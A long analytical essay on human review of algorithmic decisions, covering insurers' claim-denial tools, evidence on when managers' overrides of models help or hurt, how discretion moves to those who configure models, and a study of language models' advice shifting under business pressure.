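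The target does not measure how often predictions were overridden, because longer and shorter stays can cancel out. If five patients stay four days longer than predicted and five leave four days early, the total matches the prediction even though no individual stay does. In 2023 the calculation included patients who soon returned to hospital, so their short stays could offset the extra days of others. Former case managers said that physicians denied most of their requests for longer stays, but there is no count of how often physicians departed from the prediction. When Ross and Herman asked NaviHealth how often it denied patients admission to rehabilitation, a related decision, the company said it did not know.

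The company does not deny that the target existed. It said the 1% figure came from company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, and one said NaviHealth fired her partly for missing it. UnitedHealth said that NaviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria.

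The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their best-known claim is that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, explains that this is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients are said to have appealed. On those figures, 20 people in 10,000 would appeal and 18 would win, leaving 9,980 denials untested. The 90% can't simply be applied to those denials because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, though some patients may have been too ill to appeal a bad decision.

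In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract to go ahead, because UnitedHealth had written in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A year later, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records of how it developed and used nH Predict, including whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement. The order cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and the algorithm in 2019. The increase alone doesn't show how much was due to the algorithm and how much to NaviHealth's other rules.

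The order expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. On September 1, 2026, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

### Why people sign

| | What the signer had to go on | Time | Recorded departures | Pressure to agree |
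|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Own interview with the person | Too little for detailed consideration | Just under 1% | Fear of supervisors |
| RisCanvi | Colleagues' findings | Not reported | 5% or fewer, by an official's estimate | None reported |
| Cigna | No patient records, say former staff | 1.2 seconds on average | Unknown | Monthly scorecards of cases cleared |
| nH Predict | The patient's records | Not reported for physicians | Unknown | Targets for the case managers below them |

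Lack of evidence can explain the Cigna denials, because a doctor without the file has nothing to check the list against. But the Polish clerks had met the people they were profiling, and they almost never rejected a result. At NaviHealth, the case managers had the evidence and often disagreed with the algorithm, but they could not sign. Giving signers access to the evidence may therefore achieve little unless they also have time to use it and can disagree without suffering for it.

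Departing from an output often takes more work than accepting it. At NaviHealth, supervisors asked case managers why they had deviated from the predicted date, and those who did so repeatedly faced questions about whether they needed retraining. A single compulsory text box could create the same imbalance in many systems. If accepting a recommendation takes two minutes and refusing it takes 17 because of the written reason, ten refusals take as long as 85 acceptances. Someone with 60 cases to clear that day will soon learn to accept some recommendations they would otherwise refuse.

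Fear of blame has a similar effect, and it can push decisions in one direction. A prison validator who lowers a risk rating may have to explain herself if the inmate commits a crime on leave. If she leaves a needlessly high rating in place, the inmate stays inside, and nobody finds out that he would have behaved well. She may therefore readily raise ratings she thinks are too low but hardly ever lower those she thinks are too high.

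Adherence targets are more serious because they also make the prediction look accurate. If staff end payment on the 17th day because the algorithm predicted 17 days, the patient will often leave around then, and the record will show a correct forecast. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay is "not some biological variable", since it also depends on things like family support and what patients can afford. If a company retrained its model on stays it had cut short, the new predictions would reflect its own payment policy.

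### Remedies and how to test them

*The looming AI risk* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, recommends giving managers real power to override algorithms, protecting their time to think, and judging them on the quality of their decisions. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva similarly argues that people must be able to object without being penalized. The advice is sensible, but neither article tests it in a trial.

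An employer can correct the imbalance in effort by requiring reasons for acceptances as well as refusals. If a clerk must write two sentences either way, she no longer saves time by agreeing. However, she may paste the same two sentences into every acceptance or ask a language model to write them. Requiring reasons for every refusal and only a random tenth of acceptances would take less time, but it would bring back most of the imbalance. It would be better to sample both at the same rate.

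Caseload limits have some experimental support, since people in the small study by Rastogi and colleagues rejected more wrong predictions when they had more time. Limits can also change which decisions a company makes. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PXDX list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. If Cigna had been required to review each claim this way, it would probably have kept paying for the test without review.

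An employer can test directly for rubber-stamping by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong, as Rastogi and colleagues did in their experiment, and counting how many the approver rejects. If she approves all 20 planted errors, she is probably catching fewer than about 14% of errors like them, even if she had good reasons for approving everything else. Because an employer's cases involve real people, someone must stop each planted decision before it takes effect. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones, because a clerk may easily notice an applicant aged 140 and still miss a plausible score based on the wrong interview answer.

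In a blind second review, a second person decides a random sample of cases from the original files without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. This doesn't require any false outputs. One Cigna director denied 60,000 claims in a month. At five minutes each, reviewing a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, while reviewing all of them would take 5,000. If the second doctor would have paid 30 of the 300, that would suggest that an independent review would have paid about 6,000 of the month's claims, with a margin of error of roughly 2,000. Careful doctors also disagree with one another, so two of them should review some of the same files blind. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the director, the sample would be weak evidence that the director had been careless.

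Neither test helps much if approvers who start refusing bad outputs miss their targets. An employer can drop an adherence target without buying anything, and could compare decisions before and after. UnitedHealth made a similar change in November 2023, when managers told staff handling rehabilitation requests that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". NaviHealth said an internal review had prompted the change. Ross and Herman give no approval rates from before or after it. In the dispute over nH Predict, the Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of policies and staff incentives going back to 2017, two years before it began using the algorithm. Those records could show whether reviewers' decisions changed when their targets did.

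## When managers override the model, and whether it helps

Managers who have the time and freedom to refuse a model's recommendations will refuse some good ones as well as some bad ones. Critics of overrides argue that managers mostly add error and bias when they depart from a model, so an organisation gains when they lose control of the decision. Defenders argue that managers know things the model doesn't and catch its failures.

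Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, express both views in one model. A manager who sees a test score for each applicant values the applicant at

(1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression, and k is the weight she gives it. Suppose the higher-scoring applicant has a = 10 and b = 0, and the lower-scoring one has a = 8 and b = 6. She picks the first if k is 0, but if k is 0.5, she values them at 5 and 7 and picks the second.

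A manager might pick the lower-scoring applicant because she is biased, or because she learned something in the interview that the test missed. Both reasons lead to more overrides, so the override rate can't distinguish them, but how the hires turn out might. If managers override only when they have better information, those who override more often should make better hires. If they make worse ones, some of their overrides probably come from bias or mistakes.

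### Why a record of overrides can mislead

Managers tend to override the tool in unusual cases, which may turn out badly whoever decides them. Comparing these decisions with those where managers followed the tool therefore may not show whether overriding helps.

Suppose a manager filling 100 vacancies hires the tool's first choice for 80 ordinary jobs but overrides it for 20 night-shift jobs that people often leave.

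| | Vacancies | Her hires who stay a year | Tool's first choices who would have stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows the tool | 80 | 64 (80%) | 64 (80%) |
| She overrides it | 20 | 8 (40%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 69 |

Most of her overrides fail, and they succeed half as often as her other decisions. Yet the company has three more lasting hires than if she had always followed the tool. A good record can be just as misleading. If she had overridden the tool for 20 easy vacancies and 17 of her hires had stayed, her 85% success rate would look excellent, even if 19 of the tool's choices would have stayed.

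The employer's records don't contain the 5 or the 19, because it never hired those people. Sometimes records don't show how an override turned out. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for estimating the accuracy of bail decisions despite this gap. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. These findings are strong evidence against giving every judge the same discretion, since one in ten at least matched the algorithm.

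### Hiring against the test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Half the workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. The test seems to have helped, because people hired after the firms introduced it stayed about 25% longer.

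The researchers then counted how often each of 445 managers had hired someone over a higher-rated applicant. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows compete for five jobs, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow. She has put that yellow ahead of six greens. If she had hired five yellows, she would have put each of them ahead of ten greens, making the maximum of 50 exceptions, so her exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average in the study was 22%.

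Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 6% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. A firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were at the 90th.

One weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down, the manager who then hired a yellow would appear to have made an exception. The result held up when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

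They also partly filled in the column missing from the table above, using applicants whom a manager passed over but who got a job at the same firm in a later month. Greens and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red did. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The applicants hired later may have been the best of those passed over, so these figures could overstate how much the managers' exceptions shortened stays.

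The study is good evidence that many of these managers would have done better by following the test more often, but it is weaker evidence about managers in other jobs. The recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and the work involved simple individual tasks. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs.

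### Stock and prices

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report a more direct test run by a car parts retailer. The retailer's tool recommended removing some products from some stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products that merchants wanted to keep, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchant in the rest. The experiment therefore shows what happened to the same product with and without the override.

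The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products in their growth stage. Growth-stage products have a shorter sales history, which may explain why the merchants' knowledge was more useful there. The retailer could therefore gain by letting merchants overrule the tool only on growth-stage products.

It may also matter when people intervene. A later experiment at a US car-parts chain, summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, let people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm instead of overruling its final output. Profits rose by 4.92% on average, and by more for products with high margins or little historical data. An employee who knows that a local garage is closing can lower the sales forecast and let the algorithm calculate how much to stock,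 which it probably does better than the employee.

At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, managers overrode a pricing tool for reasons that had little to do with private knowledge. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the managers who each set clearance prices for all of Zara's stores in a country. The tool had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot, and the managers' pay rose with revenue, so they had good reason to follow it. Yet in the winter 2010 sales, they departed from its price 39% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 54% in franchise countries.

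When Zara's managers overrode the pricing tool, they mostly cut prices too early. The tool's median recommendation was to leave a price alone, but the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Before they had the tool, managers marked down anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales. They kept doing so even though the tool was meant to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Showing managers a measure of their revenue made no clear difference. After Zara also showed them their own figure from the previous year, franchise managers followed the tool about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers in the other countries.

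Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured how often managers followed the tool but not what each override cost, and some of the price cuts may have been right. The 5.8% is the gain from introducing the tool in the pilot, so it doesn't measure the loss from overriding it.

In an experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, allocators overruled an algorithm they could understand more readily than an opaque one. The understandable algorithm was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, while the opaque one used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that when the two performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 employees and concluded, in *Why Providing Humans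 with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, that allocators rejected recommendations because they thought they understood a complex process better than they did.

### When the score itself is wrong

The best evidence for the other side comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be taken from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

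A technical fault made some of the tool's scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated them and examined 11,802 reports in which workers had seen a score and had a real choice about whether to investigate. Among reports displaying a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right.

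The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. In that same range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly put in the group requiring a supervisor's approval to dismiss, compared with 66% of all reports in that group.

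The workers may not have noticed that the tool was faulty. They had the call and the county's records, including information that the faulty score had missed, so they could reach a better answer without suspecting the score. It also helped that they paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose more of the high-risk ones.

Even a very accurate model can fail when its data are wrong, so people who can overrule it are a safeguard. Suppose their overrides lower accuracy by one percentage point in a normal week but raise it by 20 points in a week when the data are faulty. Allowing overrides then raises average accuracy if the data are faulty more than one week in 21, or about two and a half weeks a year. An organisation that can detect faults automatically needs this safeguard less.

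Managers can also have useful knowledge that checking the tool for faults would not reveal. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment in which Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly assigned analysts to receive lists of cases from either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower among analysts who received the algorithm's lists. The experiment tested replacing managers, not letting them override the algorithm, but it shows that their discretion had some value. One possible reason is that they knew which cases suited which analysts.

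### Using private knowledge well

Managers gain little from having information the model lacks if they can't tell when it matters. Suppose a tool predicts that a shop will sell 100 coats. The manager knows that roadworks will close the street and correctly expects to sell 60, but she orders 80. The next week she has only a hunch that she will sell 120. The tool again predicts 100 and is right, but she orders 110. Both times she moves halfway from her own estimate to the tool's, a weight of advice of 0.5, when she should have ignored the tool the first time and followed it the second.

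Balakrishnan and colleagues call this habit naive advice weighting. In three experiments on predicting demand, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people relied on the algorithm too much when their private information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. In the coat example, the manager would learn that the tool had already accounted for last winter's sales but not the roadworks.

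The Tapestry result concerns a different kind of transparency, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. A manager can use a list of inputs to see what information the tool lacks, while seeing a simple formula encourages her to second-guess how the tool uses the information it has. An employer might provide the list before the formula, but should test the effect on its own managers.

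The same introduction describes a field experiment on loans by Wang and colleagues, in which people and algorithms working together did better than either alone in all four arrangements tested. The gains depended on disagreement, and were larger when reviewers overruled the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its output. Employers reading a written override can therefore look for a specific fact or contradiction, which is a better reason than a general feeling that the score is too low.

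### People, AI and the two together

Most of the tools in these studies are old. Zara's data end in 2013 and Allegheny's in 2017, and people may have less room to improve on newer models. Laboratory experiments cover far more tools and tasks, but few involve managers making real decisions.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and gains were greater in tasks that involved creating content.

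Whether combining people and AI helped depended heavily on which performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same analysis that the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. People who outperform a tool may be able to tell when to use it, while those who do worse seem to reject too much of its good advice. According to the same paper, the findings are limited because the experiments predate the most advanced language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories.

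An October 2026 update covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

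If performance follows a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means the average result from a person with AI falls at about the 36th percentile of results from the better of the two alone. More capable AI has not removed the loss. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, the experiments varied widely, and the researchers checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

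The comparison is also demanding because it picks the better performer after the results are in, whereas an employer has to choose between its managers and a model beforehand. It also averages over whole experiments, while an employer can split the work. In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. That is consistent with the car-parts results, where merchants helped with some products and did harm with others.

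Practice with feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. It found tentative evidence that combining people and AI worked better in the studies that did help participants learn. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't.

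### What a more accurate model leaves unsettled

A model can predict its target better than every manager and still lead to the wrong decision if the organisation values something else. The Allegheny score predicts certain events in a child's future, but workers also have to consider what the caller said, whether someone has recently investigated the family and how many investigators are available. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker can trust the score and still have a good reason to depart from it.

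An organisation can often check whether managers are pursuing another goal. Managers who hired against the job test might have been accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign of this. Their estimate rules out all but a very small gain in output from a higher exception rate. At Zara, managers were pursuing a goal other than revenue, which was the company's goal and the one the tool was designed for.

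Another argument for letting managers keep deciding is that they may lose the skill if they stop using it. The Allegheny workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask, but didn't test, whether people trained with it from the start would catch as many wrong scores. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills, and none of the field studies above measured managers' unaided judgement before and after years with a tool. An agency could test this by having experienced and newly trained workers judge the same sample of old reports without scores, and repeating the exercise each year.

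## How discretion moves to whoever controls the model

Discretion is room to choose between outcomes that the rules allow. A hiring manager overrides a model one case at a time, while the people who build and configure it make choices that apply to every case, including those she never sees. She can lose much of her discretion when somebody changes a setting in the model, even though she keeps her job title and her right to refuse, and still signs the offers.

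A model controller is whoever sets a model's objective, data, thresholds or defaults. This may be a vendor, a data team or a head office, and often several of them share the role.

### From case workers to system designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They started from the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called police officers, teachers and welfare officials "street-level bureaucrats". Lipsky argued that they in effect make policy, because they decide how general rules apply to the person in front of them.

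Bovens and Zouridis distinguished three kinds of public agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official judges the case and uses a computer mainly to record the result. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts on a screen, and the software guides or restricts the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design the system, manage the process or answer the public's questions.

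Two of their examples were Dutch traffic fines and student grants. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can let him off with a warning. When a camera photographs the car instead, and software reads the number plate and sends the fine, no officer considers the case. Someone has still decided how far over the limit a car must be going to trigger the camera, and that decision applies to every driver on the road.

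Turning a law into software means settling questions the law leaves open. Suppose students who live away from home get larger grants. The designer has to decide whether a student qualifies if she rents a room but sleeps at her parents' house three nights a week. Two officials might have decided her case differently, but the designer's decision applies to every student like her. Bovens and Zouridis saw an advantage in this, because it leaves less room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions. They also worried about unforeseen hardship, and about designers making what amounted to legal choices without the usual checks on lawmakers and officials.

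Their account fits agencies that apply detailed rules to many similar cases better than it fits hiring, and it predates the widespread use of models that learn from data. A designer who writes a rule about students' addresses can read it and defend it, but a data team that trains a hiring model on past decisions may be unable to state the resulting rule, even though the team chooses the data and the objective. Some of the discretion then belongs to the people who made those past decisions, even if they left the company years ago.

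### Settings that decide many cases

Six kinds of choice can change the outcome for whole groups of applicants.

| Choice | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable, or what the model predicts | Sales in the first year instead of staying for two years | A strong seller who changes jobs often moves up the list |
| Training data | Which current employees count as good examples | Applicants unlike them score lower |
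| Threshold | 70 instead of 68 | People who score 68 or 69 leave the queue |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts | A rejection email goes out, or the file waits |
| Display | Twenty applicants per page, sorted by score | The manager may never open page six |
| Update | The vendor replaces the model | The same CV gets a different score |

Suppose the employer with 600 applicants per job fills 20 jobs a year, and the tool removes everyone who scores below 68. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, the tool keeps about 151 people per job. Recruiters complain about their workload, so an analyst raises the threshold to 70, and the tool keeps about 121. The change takes a few seconds and removes about 30 more people per job, or 600 a year.

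The managers still review about 2,430 applications a year. If they override the tool in a tenth of them, they change its recommendation for about 240 people. The analyst's one edit affects 600 applicants, more than twice as many, and no manager reopens those cases because they don't appear in her queue.

All of those 600 people lose a chance of having their applications read, but at most 20 of them lose a job, since there are only 20 jobs. The stakes are higher where places are unlimited. If a benefits agency uses the same kind of threshold to decide who qualifies, all 600 could lose a payment.

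Changing the target variable can affect even more people and is harder to notice. It may reorder all 12,000 applicants without changing how many pass, so a manager who watches only the length of her queue would see no difference.

### From summary to automatic rejection

An employer can hand over discretion without deciding to. The article in Chief Talent Officer describes a screening tool that starts by summarising résumés and later ranks them. Somebody then sets a cutoff because recruiters can't cope with the volume, and eventually the cutoff triggers automatic rejection emails. Each change saves time, but nobody approves the tool's overall shift from giving information to making decisions.

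The article is an opinion piece and does not follow an actual employer through these steps. But in the survey it cites, 19% of organisations using automation or AI in hiring said their tools had overlooked or excluded qualified applicants or employees, a figure that includes only the mistakes they knew about.

A tool's influence can grow even if its settings stay the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system limited to giving advice gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. A check at launch can therefore find little danger in any single answer but miss influence that develops later. A manager might read every file in January and by June open only those with surprising scores. A log of configuration changes would not show this shift, so an employer needs to repeat its tests of both managers' behaviour and the software.

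Staff sometimes take discretion back by changing what goes into the model, as the Polish job-centre clerks could. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl found a clearer case in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, a study of a large European bank that rewarded loan officers for lending more. When an applicant's score fell short of the bank's cutoff, officers often altered the entries and ran the model again. Loans approved after more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were often getting round the cutoff rather than correcting mistakes.

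Adjusting inputs isn't always harmful. The staff who changed sales forecasts at the car-parts chain were allowed to, and profits rose. The loan officers were paid for volume, and the bank's final record of a loan showed the model's approval. If the bank later retrained its model on such records, the training data would include the altered entries.

### The officers who translated crime predictions

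Influence can also pass to people who neither build the model nor sign the decision. For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva spent 31 months observing how the Dutch police introduced an algorithm that predicted crime. The police assigned a group of intelligence officers to explain the algorithm's predictions to police managers.

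The intelligence officers began as messengers, who passed the predictions on. They then became interpreters, who added explanations that made the predictions usable. Finally they became curators, who selected what to pass on and replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgements. Neither the officers nor the managers could find out how the algorithm had reached a prediction, and the managers had no good way to challenge the officers' version.

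According to the summary of the study in *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), police officers found it increasingly hard to make sense of the reports and came to depend on the intelligence officers to interpret them. A manager who thought she was following the algorithm might have been following a colleague's judgement. An audit that compared her decisions only with the report she received would miss this, because the report already contained that judgement. The auditor would also need the original prediction.

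The study followed one police force, so it can't show how common this is. It also doesn't establish whether the officers' judgements were better than the predictions they replaced. If the officers knew, for example, that a festival would fill a street on Saturday, their influence may have helped the force, but nobody had given them the authority to choose where patrols went.

People who explain a model's outputs don't always gain control over them. Mayer and colleagues studied loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. In all three, senior management had introduced an AI tool to make decisions these experts used to make. The experts couldn't easily overrule the tool, but they still had to present its results to customers or managers. Those who learned what their clients needed to know and adapted their explanations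 made the decisions easier to accept and strengthened their own authority. Other experts left clients with decisions they could neither understand nor endorse.

A loan consultant in this position can keep a customer's trust but cannot change whether the customer gets a loan. The Dutch police intelligence officers had more influence because they could change a prediction before it reached the decision-maker, while the loan consultants received a decision the tool had already made.

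### Rents that managers could refuse

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords of large apartment buildings. Property managers could refuse its recommendations. In 2022 ProPublica reported that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them, according to former RealPage employees. RealPage has said that customers accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases.

The definition of acceptance may explain part of the gap. Suppose a manager would have asked $1,900 for a flat, but the software recommends $2,000 and she sets the rent at $1,990. If only exact matches count as acceptance, she has refused the recommendation, although she has moved 90% of the way to it.

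In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage. They alleged that its software used private data from competing landlords and helped them align their rents. According to the complaint, a property manager who wanted to depart from a recommendation had to justify doing so, and a RealPage pricing adviser could take the disagreement to the manager's superior. Landlords could also turn on a feature called auto-accept, which applied recommendations within set limits without anyone's approval.

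Those limits can matter more than the right to refuse. Suppose a landlord automatically accepts any change of up to 3%, with no limit on the total. If the software recommends a 2% rise every month, the asking rent will be almost 27% higher at the end of the year. The property manager keeps her right to refuse throughout, but none of the twelve recommendations reaches her.

RealPage denied breaking the law. It said that landlords set their own prices and could always reject a recommendation, that the software also recommended lower rents when demand was weak, and that a housing shortage was to blame for high rents. An acceptance rate can't settle that dispute. Even if managers rejected half of the recommendations, the ones they followed could still have raised rents, and a high acceptance rate wouldn't by itself prove collusion.

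The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Under the settlement, the software would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. The company would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept an outside monitor. These terms mostly govern how the model works, so they could affect every rent it recommends without relying on property managers to reject more recommendations.

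California took a different approach in a law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it forbids coercing another business into adopting a price recommended by a common pricing algorithm (roughly, one that several competitors use and that draws on competitors' data). This protects a landlord's freedom to reject a recommended price, but a landlord that chooses auto-accept may still leave its property managers with little to decide.

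### What a vendor lets a language model recommend

RealPage's customers could see the rent they were asked to accept, but a company that asks a general language model for advice may find it harder to tell what the vendor has decided in advance. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, divides control over such advice into three levels. Vendors shape the model through training, organisations write the standing instructions and design the workflow, and users ask the questions and judge the answers. A customer of a commercial service can usually control only the second and third levels.

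Park tested how far a change of business context could shift recommendations. He wrote 20 short scenarios with two options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source. Park expected a vendor's training to favour the second, cautious option.

Each model received every scenario in four versions. One had no added pressure, and the others stressed duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or threats from competitors. Park collected 50 answers to each version, or 4,000 per model. He counted a reversal when at least half of a model's answers favoured the cautious option without pressure but fewer than half did under pressure.

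| Model | Scenarios that started out cautious | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct version | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |

The denominators differ because each eligible scenario had three pressured versions. The instruct version of Llama has been trained to follow instructions and behave as its developer prefers, while the base version has not. Comparing the two is the strongest part of the design because they have the same architecture.

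Park also calculated how far a model's answers would have to move before a reversal was possible. If p is the chance that it recommends the cautious option without pressure, the minimum distance to an even split is

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

This distance is a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is about 0.02 when p is 0.6, 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a model that starts out nearly certain has to move much further to reverse. In the instruct version of Llama, two of the four scenarios with the shortest distances reversed at least once, and none of the nine with the longest did.

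The results also varied by subject and vendor. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never reversed in scenarios about physical safety or honesty. In scenarios about third parties' welfare, GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine pressured versions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. A company that changed vendor could therefore get different advice on the same dilemma without changing its policy.

In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. The base version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. For the instruct version, the figures were 28% and 42%. The weights were about as uneven after the extra training as before, so the training had mostly changed which group ranked first.

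The experiments don't establish Park's conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem. Each pressured version added only brief context, such as a warning that bankruptcy was likely within months. A real company might supply a detailed policy, the relevant law and its own past decisions, and Park tested none of these. The food factory's crisis may also be a poor reason to keep producing contaminated food, so a low reversal rate isn't necessarily a fault.

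One weakness in the comparison between the Llama versions is that the base version chose the cautious option in 49% of its answers overall, close to chance. It may have had no consistent preference, or it may have processed the questions poorly, since it sometimes failed to give a usable answer. It strongly favoured shareholders in the second experiment, which suggests that its answers weren't just noise. All four models were also small, and larger or newer models might respond to context differently. The experiments are best read as a reason for a company to run similar tests on the model it uses, with its own policies and cases.

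### One vendor, many employers

When many employers buy from the same vendor, its choices can affect a person's chances at all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to jobs at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the applicants played online games from the vendor pymetrics, whose models used the results to recommend them or not.

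Each employer influenced its model mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees as examples of good performers. The vendor supplied the games and the comparison group, and built the model. In the form the researchers analysed, a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", though some employers saw finer grades. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Because a job drew about 2,400 applications on average, the researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would read those without a recommendation.

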